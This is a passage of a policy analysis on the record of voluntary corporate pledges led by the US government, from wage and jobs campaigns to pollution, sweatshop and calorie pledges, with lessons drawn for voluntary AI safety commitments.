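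The total was so large because many kinds of training counted as an "opportunity", including apprenticeships, continuing education and on-the-job training for a company's existing staff. A two-year apprenticeship and a short course could each add one to the total. Walmart promised a million opportunities, but it had been training staff at its own academies since 2016. The pledge itself created no jobs, though politicians sometimes talked as if it had.

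The pledge also had no baseline. A company that already trained 20,000 people a year could promise 100,000 training places over five years and keep that promise without training anyone extra. To learn what the pledge added, the White House would have had to ask each company how many people it had trained in earlier years and how it had counted them.

Companies faced no penalty for missing a target, and Joe Biden's administration did not continue the campaign. The campaign's page disappeared from the White House website when Trump left office in January 2021, about halfway through the five years. Many companies probably kept their promises anyway, but nobody appears to have published a final count. Trump's four-year pledge on AI education, from 2025, could easily end the same way.

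### How long the promises lasted, and why

| Campaign | How long it lasted | Pressure on companies | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoover, 1929 | Almost two years | Publicity, and perhaps fear of labor laws | Delayed wage cuts by up to three months at companies that met him, possibly by much less |
| Roosevelt, 1933 | About five months for most industries, then binding codes | Threat of a boycott, and codes on the way | Nearly 2.5 million jobs from shorter hours, with almost half lost to higher wages |
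| Johnson, 1965 | Almost three years, then mandatory limits | The prospect of compulsory controls | Unclear, though companies borrowed more abroad |
| Carter, 1978 | Just over two years | Naming companies, and loss of federal contracts | No discernible effect on inflation, according to Congress's auditors |
| Trump, 2018 | Two and a half of the planned five years | Publicity | Nobody appears to have measured it |

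None of the five campaigns lasted three years as a voluntary program. Hoover's promise became too expensive for companies as the Depression deepened, and Carter's and Trump's programs ended when a new president took office. Roosevelt and Johnson replaced theirs with binding rules, which they could do quickly because they already had a statute to use. A president has no comparable statute on AI safety, though export controls and the Defense Production Act cover parts of it.

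Penalties mattered less than whether companies expected to face them. Roosevelt's threat of a boycott worked for a few months even though officials had not taken away any emblems, but it weakened as companies saw that cheating rarely had consequences. Carter had a stronger penalty on paper, but oil producers could push prices up much faster than American companies could hold them down.

The pledges that required the least of companies also met the least resistance. Trump's mostly let companies count training they might have done anyway. Hoover's was partly like this at first, because many executives already believed that high wages kept up demand, but it became a sacrifice as profits fell. Roosevelt asked for an immediate change that employers would not otherwise have made together, and his campaign has the clearest measured effect. A long list of signatures is therefore weak evidence that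 a pledge has changed much, since companies may have signed only because it required very little.

### What carries over to AI safety

Wage promises are much easier to check than promises about AI. Workers could see a pay cut in their next pay packet, unions complained about it, and newspapers reported it. Even so, almost a century later, nobody can be sure how much Hoover's request affected wages. A promise to have "robust" controls on a model gives researchers far less to check. Promises of training places are more like promises about AI, because the companies themselves decide what counts.

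In another way, AI safety is better suited to a pledge. One employer that keeps wages high can't do much for the national economy, so Hoover's plan needed thousands of companies to join. But an AI developer that tests its own model carefully makes that model safer even if no other company does the same. A few companies also build most of the leading models, so the White House needs far fewer signatures. The Accord's six signatories could therefore achieve more by themselves than six employers could have in 1929.

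This advantage would shrink if companies abandoned their promises as the steel companies did. Once U.S. Steel and Bethlehem cut wages, competitors that still paid the old rate had higher costs. An AI developer that delays releases for more testing could face similar pressure if a rival stopped delaying its own.

The results of pledges are hard to judge in both economic policy and AI. Inflation and unemployment change every month for many reasons, so economists have plenty of data but struggle to isolate the effect of a pledge. AI catastrophes are, one hopes, rare or nonexistent, so ten years without one could mean that the Accord worked, that the danger was smaller than people feared, or that everyone was lucky. Measuring things that happen often, such as how many models reach the public without outside testing, would be more useful.

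Hoover's campaign also suggests that a pledge should not be judged only by whether companies keep it. If Ohanian is even partly right, the country would have been better off had companies broken their word sooner. An AI pledge could go wrong in the same way, for example if companies kept running a test that no longer detected the most serious dangers. Companies can at least rewrite a pledge quickly, provided somebody is checking whether it still makes sense.

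Carter's program is the most useful precedent for a president who wants a stronger pledge without waiting for Congress. The White House could require AI companies with large federal contracts to certify that an external auditor had checked their controls. This requirement should be easiest to defend for the models that agencies buy, because an unsafe model is a worse product, and harder to justify for models sold only to the public.

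The legal risk is greater than it was in 1979. In a later opinion, the Justice Department called *Kahn* the leading case on this power and used it to defend Bill Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers. But in 1996 the appeals court that had decided *Kahn* struck down Clinton's order because it conflicted with labor law. After Biden required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, several other appeals courts ruled that he had probably exceeded his authority under the purchasing law. A narrow rule about the AI systems the government uses would be much more likely to survive in court than an attempt to govern the whole industry through government contracts.

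## Earlier government-led pledges on pollution, clothing and food

Hoover and Carter asked nearly every large employer to cooperate at the same time, so economists had few other companies to use as a comparison. Since the 1990s, the US government has also run pledge campaigns that only some companies joined, on matters outsiders can measure, such as toxic waste. Researchers have compared companies that signed with those that didn't, and several found that the pledges changed much less than the official totals suggested.

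The president led only some of these campaigns. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran the one on toxic chemicals, and the Energy Department negotiated with the electricity industry on the one for greenhouse gases. Bill Clinton launched the clothing pledge himself, and Michelle Obama, then First Lady, was the public face of the food industry's pledge on calories.

### Why signatories differ from other companies

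Suppose company A already plans to replace an old factory, which will cut its pollution by 40% over five years. Company B has no such plan and will cut its pollution by 10%. If an agency asks both for a pledge, A will probably sign, since signing brings it praise and requires no change to its plans, and B will probably refuse. If so, five years later A will have cut its pollution by 30 percentage points more than B even though the pledge changed nothing, a problem economists call selection.

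Differences between the companies that sign a pledge and those that don't can also hide a real effect. If the dirtiest companies sign to repair their reputations, they may still pollute more than non-signers even after the pledge has made them improve.

Researchers have two main ways to deal with this. They can estimate how likely each company was to sign, given its size, its past pollution and the political pressure on it, and then check whether signing made a difference beyond what those facts predict. Or they can check whether the gap between signatories and other companies widened once the pledge began. Both methods can fail because managers may decide whether to sign based on plans that don't appear in any data. Choosing by lottery which companies to ask would be better, but none of these campaigns did that.

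### Toxic chemicals

In February 1991, under President George H. W. Bush, EPA began asking companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. The goal was to reduce national releases from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, which gave the 33/50 program its name. Companies set their own targets. EPA gave them certificates and mentioned them in its reports, but did not penalize them for missing a target or dropping out.

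EPA (1999) reported in its final record of the program that the country reached the 50% goal a year early. The 1,294 companies that signed were 13% of those eligible, but they had accounted for 62% of the releases in 1988. By 1995 they had cut their releases by 64%, while the other companies had cut theirs by 40%. EPA could check the promises of 779 signatories against the 1988 figures, and 186 of them fell short. Those 186 promised cuts of 54 million pounds but made cuts of 14 million. The other 593 promised cuts of 316 million pounds and made cuts of 492 million.

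If the signatories would otherwise have cut their releases by 40% like everyone else, the program was responsible for about 220 million pounds of the reduction. But they were already cutting faster than other companies before EPA asked them to. EPA's totals give these average cuts per year:

| Period | Signatories | Other companies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1990, before the program | 10.8% | 3.6% | 7.2 points |
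| 1990–1995, during the program | 14.6% | 8.5% | 6.1 points |
| 1995–1996, after the program | 10.4% | 11.0% | −0.6 points |

Both groups made cuts faster after 1990, but the companies that hadn't signed sped up slightly more. On this simple test, the program had no visible effect. The test could understate the effect, because the signatories may have made their easiest cuts by 1990, and keeping up the pace may have taken more effort. Companies that didn't sign may also have copied methods from those that did.

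The GAO, Congress's auditor, noticed the same problem while the program was still running. Its report *Toxic Substances* (1994) found that about 40% of the reductions reported by 1992 had come before the program started, and that companies outside the program had made about 26%.

Binding rules also explain part of the decline. One of the 17 chemicals, the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane, accounted for a fifth of the total reduction between 1988 and 1996. It damages the ozone layer, and the United States banned its production from 1996 under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. The best evidence for the program is that releases of the targeted chemicals, excluding the two that damage the ozone layer, fell by 40% between 1990 and 1995, while releases of chemicals EPA had not targeted fell by 25%. But the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 also required cuts in some of the targeted chemicals,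 so this gap may not be due to the pledge either.

Economists who accounted for the fact that companies chose whether to join reached different conclusions. In *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) found that joining led to a statistically significant fall in chemical companies' releases between 1991 and 1993. Joining also reduced the companies' current return on investment, which suggests that they spent real money on the program, though investors seem to have expected higher long-run profits. The companies had joined partly for the publicity and partly to avoid liabilities and the cost of mandatory rules.

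Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied 19 industry groups over the whole period from 1991 to 1995 and concluded that releases fell because of an independent trend, not the program. (This is Neha Khanna; the earlier study was by Madhu Khanna.)

Later studies of individual factories did not settle the matter. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, used data on 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all signed. Some facilities had also made their own commitments to EPA, but those commitments did not reduce their releases. This is weaker evidence against the program than it seems, because a company that kept its promise by cleaning up all its factories would show no difference between them. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*,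 by Xiang Bi and Madhu Khanna, found that participants cut their releases significantly faster.

The program probably had some effect on some companies, perhaps mostly in the chemical industry in the first few years. It is much less likely to have caused most of the decline, though readers could easily get that impression from the headline that the country met its goal early. But the program was cheap. As Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* pointed out, EPA didn't have to write rules or pay to enforce them, so even a small effect might have been worth having.

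### Greenhouse gases from power plants

In 1993 Clinton promised to bring American greenhouse gas emissions back to their 1990 level by 2000. His administration was considering tradable limits on emissions, which the electric utilities hoped to avoid. On Earth Day in 1994, the utilities' trade associations signed an agreement with the Energy Department to set up a voluntary program called the Climate Challenge. Utilities then signed 124 agreements of their own, which covered about 60% of the industry's carbon emissions.

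Each utility chose its own goal, reported on it every year, and could leave at any time without penalty. In October 1996 the department announced that the utilities had promised to reduce, avoid or absorb more than 44 million metric tons of carbon, almost half of what the United States had pledged at an international summit in 1992.

Totals of "avoided" emissions are hard to interpret because they depend on a forecast. If a utility emitted 10 million tons in 1990, forecast 13 million for 2000 and then emitted 12 million, it could report that it avoided a million tons, even though its emissions rose by 20%. A higher forecast would have let it report more.

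NRDC, an environmental group, told the Senate that the industry's emissions rose by 20% between 1990 and 1999. This increase doesn't show that the program failed, because Americans were using more electricity every year and emissions might have risen faster without the pledge.

Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider (2000), in *Voluntary behavior by electric utilities*, made the first proper comparison of participants and non-participants. Among the 50 largest utilities east of the Rocky Mountains, participants did not cut their emissions significantly more than the others between 1995 and 1997. Two years is a short time to change how a power company generates electricity, so the program might have had an effect later.

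Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, followed 132 utilities until the program ended in 2000. They divided them into three groups: 62 that joined early, at a March 1995 ceremony with Vice President Al Gore, 21 that joined later, and 49 that never joined. They first estimated how likely each utility was to belong to each group, then used those estimates to explain how much carbon dioxide it emitted per unit of electricity.

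Participants as a whole did no better than other utilities. Early joiners had significantly lower emissions than utilities that never joined, but late joiners did not. The early joiners had helped design the program, were more prominent, spent more on dealing with regulators, and tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws. The late joiners had spent less on controlling air pollution than the utilities that never joined.

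Late joiners could benefit from signing even if they changed nothing, because signing could answer criticism for staying out. Nine months after the program's launch, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it hadn't joined.

The size of the early joiners' advantage is uncertain. Delmas and Montes-Sancho give it as a 14.1% reduction, but in their own example a utility that joined early goes from 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour to 0.204, a fall of 70%. A cut that large in four years would be extraordinary for a company with coal plants. Their model also compares emission rates during the program without including each utility's rate before it joined, so some early joiners may have been cleaner from the start. The study is good evidence that joining late made little difference, but weaker evidence that joining early changed what a company did.

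The 2023 AI commitments follow a similar pattern. The companies that signed first scored much higher than those that signed two months later, but this difference may also have existed before anyone signed.

President George W. Bush tried another round of climate pledges in 2003, with utilities and 12 other industries. Eileen Claussen, who ran the Pew Center on Global Climate Change, called his goal "just business as usual", according to the Los Angeles Times article *13 Industries Set Emissions Targets as Part of Bush Initiative*.

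### The same industry under a statute

While utilities were signing Climate Challenge agreements, they were also preparing to obey legal limits on sulfur dioxide from power plants. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 set these limits through the Acid Rain Program, which started in 1995 with the dirtiest plants and from 2000 covered nearly all sizeable fossil-fuel plants.

Under the law, the government issued a fixed number of allowances every year, each of which let a plant emit one ton. At the end of the year, each plant had to hand in one allowance for every ton it had emitted. A plant that cut its emissions could sell its spare allowances or save them, and a plant that emitted more than its allowances covered had to buy more.

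| | Climate Challenge | Acid Rain Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Utilities that signed | Every plant the law covered |
| Limit | Each utility's own goal | A national cap, eventually 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power plants emitted in 1980 |
| Measurement | Yearly reports by the utilities | Continuous monitors in the smokestacks |
| Penalty for missing the target | None | $2,000 per excess ton, adjusted for inflation, and the loss of an allowance for each excess ton |
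| Leaving | At any time | Only by closing the plant or ceasing to meet the law's definition |

The penalty was automatic, so EPA didn't have to persuade a judge that a company had been careless. A plant that emitted 1,000 tons more than its allowances covered would owe at least $2 million and still have to give up 1,000 allowances. In the late 1990s it could have bought those allowances for about $100,000 to $200,000, so it had no good reason to cheat, and the monitors made cheating difficult.

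EPA reported full compliance in each of the first five years. In 1995 the first group of plants emitted 5.3 million tons of sulfur dioxide, below the 8.7 million their allowances permitted, partly because companies were saving allowances for the stricter limits to come. Across the industry, emissions fell from about 15.7 million tons in 1990 to 11.2 million in 2000.

The law's effect, like the pledge's, has to be measured against what would have happened without it. Rail shipping became cheaper after Congress deregulated railroads in 1980. This lowered the price of Wyoming's low-sulfur coal for Midwestern power plants, and some would have switched to it without any law. The economist Denny Ellerman and colleagues at MIT allowed for this and still estimated that the law cut emissions in 1995 by nearly 4 million tons, or roughly 40% of what the plants would otherwise have emitted. No study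 of the Climate Challenge found an overall effect close to that size.

But sulfur dioxide was much easier to cut than carbon dioxide. A plant could switch to lower-sulfur coal or install a scrubber, a device that removes sulfur from the exhaust, and keep generating the same amount of power. In the 1990s a coal plant had no practical way to make a large cut in carbon dioxide without burning less coal. A carbon law with the same cap, monitors and penalties would have cost far more and might have met more resistance. The comparison shows that a well-designed law can get nearly perfect compliance from these companies, but not how far such a law would have cut their carbon emissions.

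The realistic alternative to the Climate Challenge may have been no action, rather than a law. Congress had argued about acid rain for most of the 1980s before it acted, and in 1993 it rejected Clinton's proposed tax on energy.

### The usual size of the effect

The economists Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer collected case studies of seven voluntary programs in the United States, Europe and Japan in their book *Reality Check* (2007). In a summary for *Resources* (2007), the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, they reported estimated effects ranging from zero to 28%. The 33/50 program had by far the largest, though they noted that a recent study of it had found the opposite. The estimated effects of the energy and climate programs were all below 10%, and typically closer to 5%.

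Climate Wise, an American program, offered companies weak incentives. RFF's *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs* estimated that it changed their spending on fuel and electricity by no more than 10%, and probably by less than 5%. Denmark offered much stronger incentives. It taxed carbon dioxide but refunded almost all of the tax to energy-intensive companies that signed an agreement, and companies that didn't follow through had to repay the refund. Estimates of the Danish program's effect ranged from 2% to 8%.

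Incentives made a bigger difference to how many companies joined. In Britain, agreements linked to an energy tax covered about 12,000 sites, almost all of those eligible. If each signatory cuts its emissions by 5%, a program covering 20% of an industry's emissions reduces the total by 1%, while one covering 90% reduces it by 4.5%.

A 5% cut can be worth having, but the economists Morgenstern and Pizer saw little case for a voluntary program when a government clearly wants companies to change a great deal. In *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, they also concluded that deep cuts in pollution require mandatory programs.

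### Clothing factories

Bill Clinton took up the issue of sweatshops after a run of scandals, including the discovery in 1996 that children in Honduras had sewn clothes sold under the name of the television host Kathie Lee Gifford. That August he brought clothing companies, unions and human rights groups to the White House, where they formed the Apparel Industry Partnership. Its members included Nike, Liz Claiborne, L.L. Bean and Patagonia.

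The group agreed on a code of conduct in April 1997. The code generally banned workers under 15, limited the normal working week to 60 hours including overtime, and required factories to pay at least the local minimum wage or the industry's usual wage, whichever was higher. The members then spent a year and a half arguing about who would check the factories. In November 1998 some of them agreed to create a monitoring body, the Fair Labor Association. The unions and a coalition of religious investors refused to join because they thought the wage standard was too low and the inspections were too weak.

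At first, companies could choose their own inspectors from a list the association had approved. In 2002 the association began choosing the factories and inspectors itself, making the visits unannounced, and publishing the findings. The arrangement became stricter after Clinton left office, which is unusual for a White House pledge. The association had its own staff and income, and it faced competition from the Worker Rights Consortium, which student activists and universities set up in 2000 because they did not trust the association.

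The association has published findings that embarrassed its members. Apple joined in January 2012, and within three months the association reported dozens of violations at Foxconn factories in China that made Apple's products. Foxconn reduced working hours, but in late 2013 the association found that many workers were still working more overtime than Chinese law allowed.

It is less clear how much the association has improved working conditions. It depends on fees from the companies it monitors, and nobody appears to have measured its effect against a good baseline. Richard Locke and colleagues at MIT studied Nike's own inspections of more than 800 supplier factories and found that conditions at most of them had stayed the same or worsened. The economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse found that activism had a clearer effect. In Indonesia in the 1990s, wages rose much more at factories that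 supplied the main targets of anti-sweatshop campaigns, such as Nike, than at similar factories. Those companies faced angry customers as well as inspectors, so the result doesn't show what inspections achieve alone.

### Calories

In May 2010, 16 large food companies, including Coca-Cola, Kraft and PepsiCo, promised to sell fewer calories in the United States. Together they would sell a trillion fewer a year by 2012 than in 2007, and 1.5 trillion fewer by 2015, according to *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*. They made the agreement with the Partnership for a Healthier America, a nonprofit linked to Michelle Obama's campaign against childhood obesity. She was the nonprofit's honorary chair, and the White House announced the pledge.

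The companies sold 6.4 trillion fewer calories in 2012 than in 2007, according to Shu Wen Ng, Barry Popkin and a colleague at the University of North Carolina, who used sales records from shops to check the result. That was more than four times the target for 2015, and came to about 78 calories per American per day.

But 1.5 trillion was only about 2.5% of the 60 trillion calories the companies had sold in 2007. Americans had been buying fewer calories from these companies for years, and the recession that began in late 2007 changed what they bought. Ng and Popkin therefore estimated what households with children would have bought if the earlier trend had continued, allowing for changes in prices and the economy. Those households bought fewer calories from the 16 companies after the pledge, but the drop was smaller than expected from the trend.

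This leaves little reason to credit the pledge with the 6.4 trillion calories, and the companies had promised less than they were already on course to deliver. But this doesn't mean that the pledge made Americans eat more, because the trend may have slowed by itself or the forecast may have been wrong.

The nonprofit also negotiated promises with individual companies, and some of these promises were more demanding. Walmart promised to get suppliers to cut the sodium in certain packaged foods by 25% and the added sugar by 10%. *Partnership for a Healthier America* reports that by December 2015 Walmart had met the sugar goal but had cut sodium by only 18%. That sodium cut may still have done more for Walmart's customers than the 16 companies did by beating their target.

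### What the more effective programs had in common

Both pledges that met their targets looked more successful because they measured progress from a year before they began. EPA launched its program in 1991 but measured from 1988. By 1990, before EPA had invited anyone to join, releases had fallen by 15%, nearly half of the first goal. The food companies signed in 2010 but measured from 2007. To learn what a pledge adds, a government should measure from the year of signing and set a target well beyond the existing trend.

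Specific, difficult goals also seem to help. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine studies of voluntary environmental programs and found disappointing results overall, which Darnall linked to weak goals, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). Companies outside a program sometimes had stronger goals than those inside it.

Real effects also tended to come where a company had something to lose. The Acid Rain Program's fine cost more than compliance, Denmark could take back a tax refund, and Nike's critics could drive away its customers. Public recognition alone has a much weaker record. Early joiners of the Climate Challenge had better results than late ones, possibly because they were under more political pressure, but pressure and early signing were too closely linked to separate their effects.

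Much of the evidence about the pollution pledges came from reports that companies were required by law to make. Congress created a public register of toxic releases in 1986, and companies had to report to it whether or not they joined EPA's program. The Acid Rain law required power plants to report their carbon dioxide emissions as well as their sulfur emissions, and Delmas and Montes-Sancho used the carbon dioxide figures to test the Climate Challenge. Voluntary reports would have been a poor substitute, since Kim and Lyon (2011), cited by Vidovic and Khanna, found that companies' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas cuts to the government were biased in the companies' favor.

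EPA invited companies to join its program in several waves between 1991 and 1994, starting with the biggest polluters. If it had chosen the order by lottery instead, economists could have settled the argument about the program's effect by comparing the companies already invited with those still waiting. This design would not work for a pledge with only six signatories, such as the Accord.
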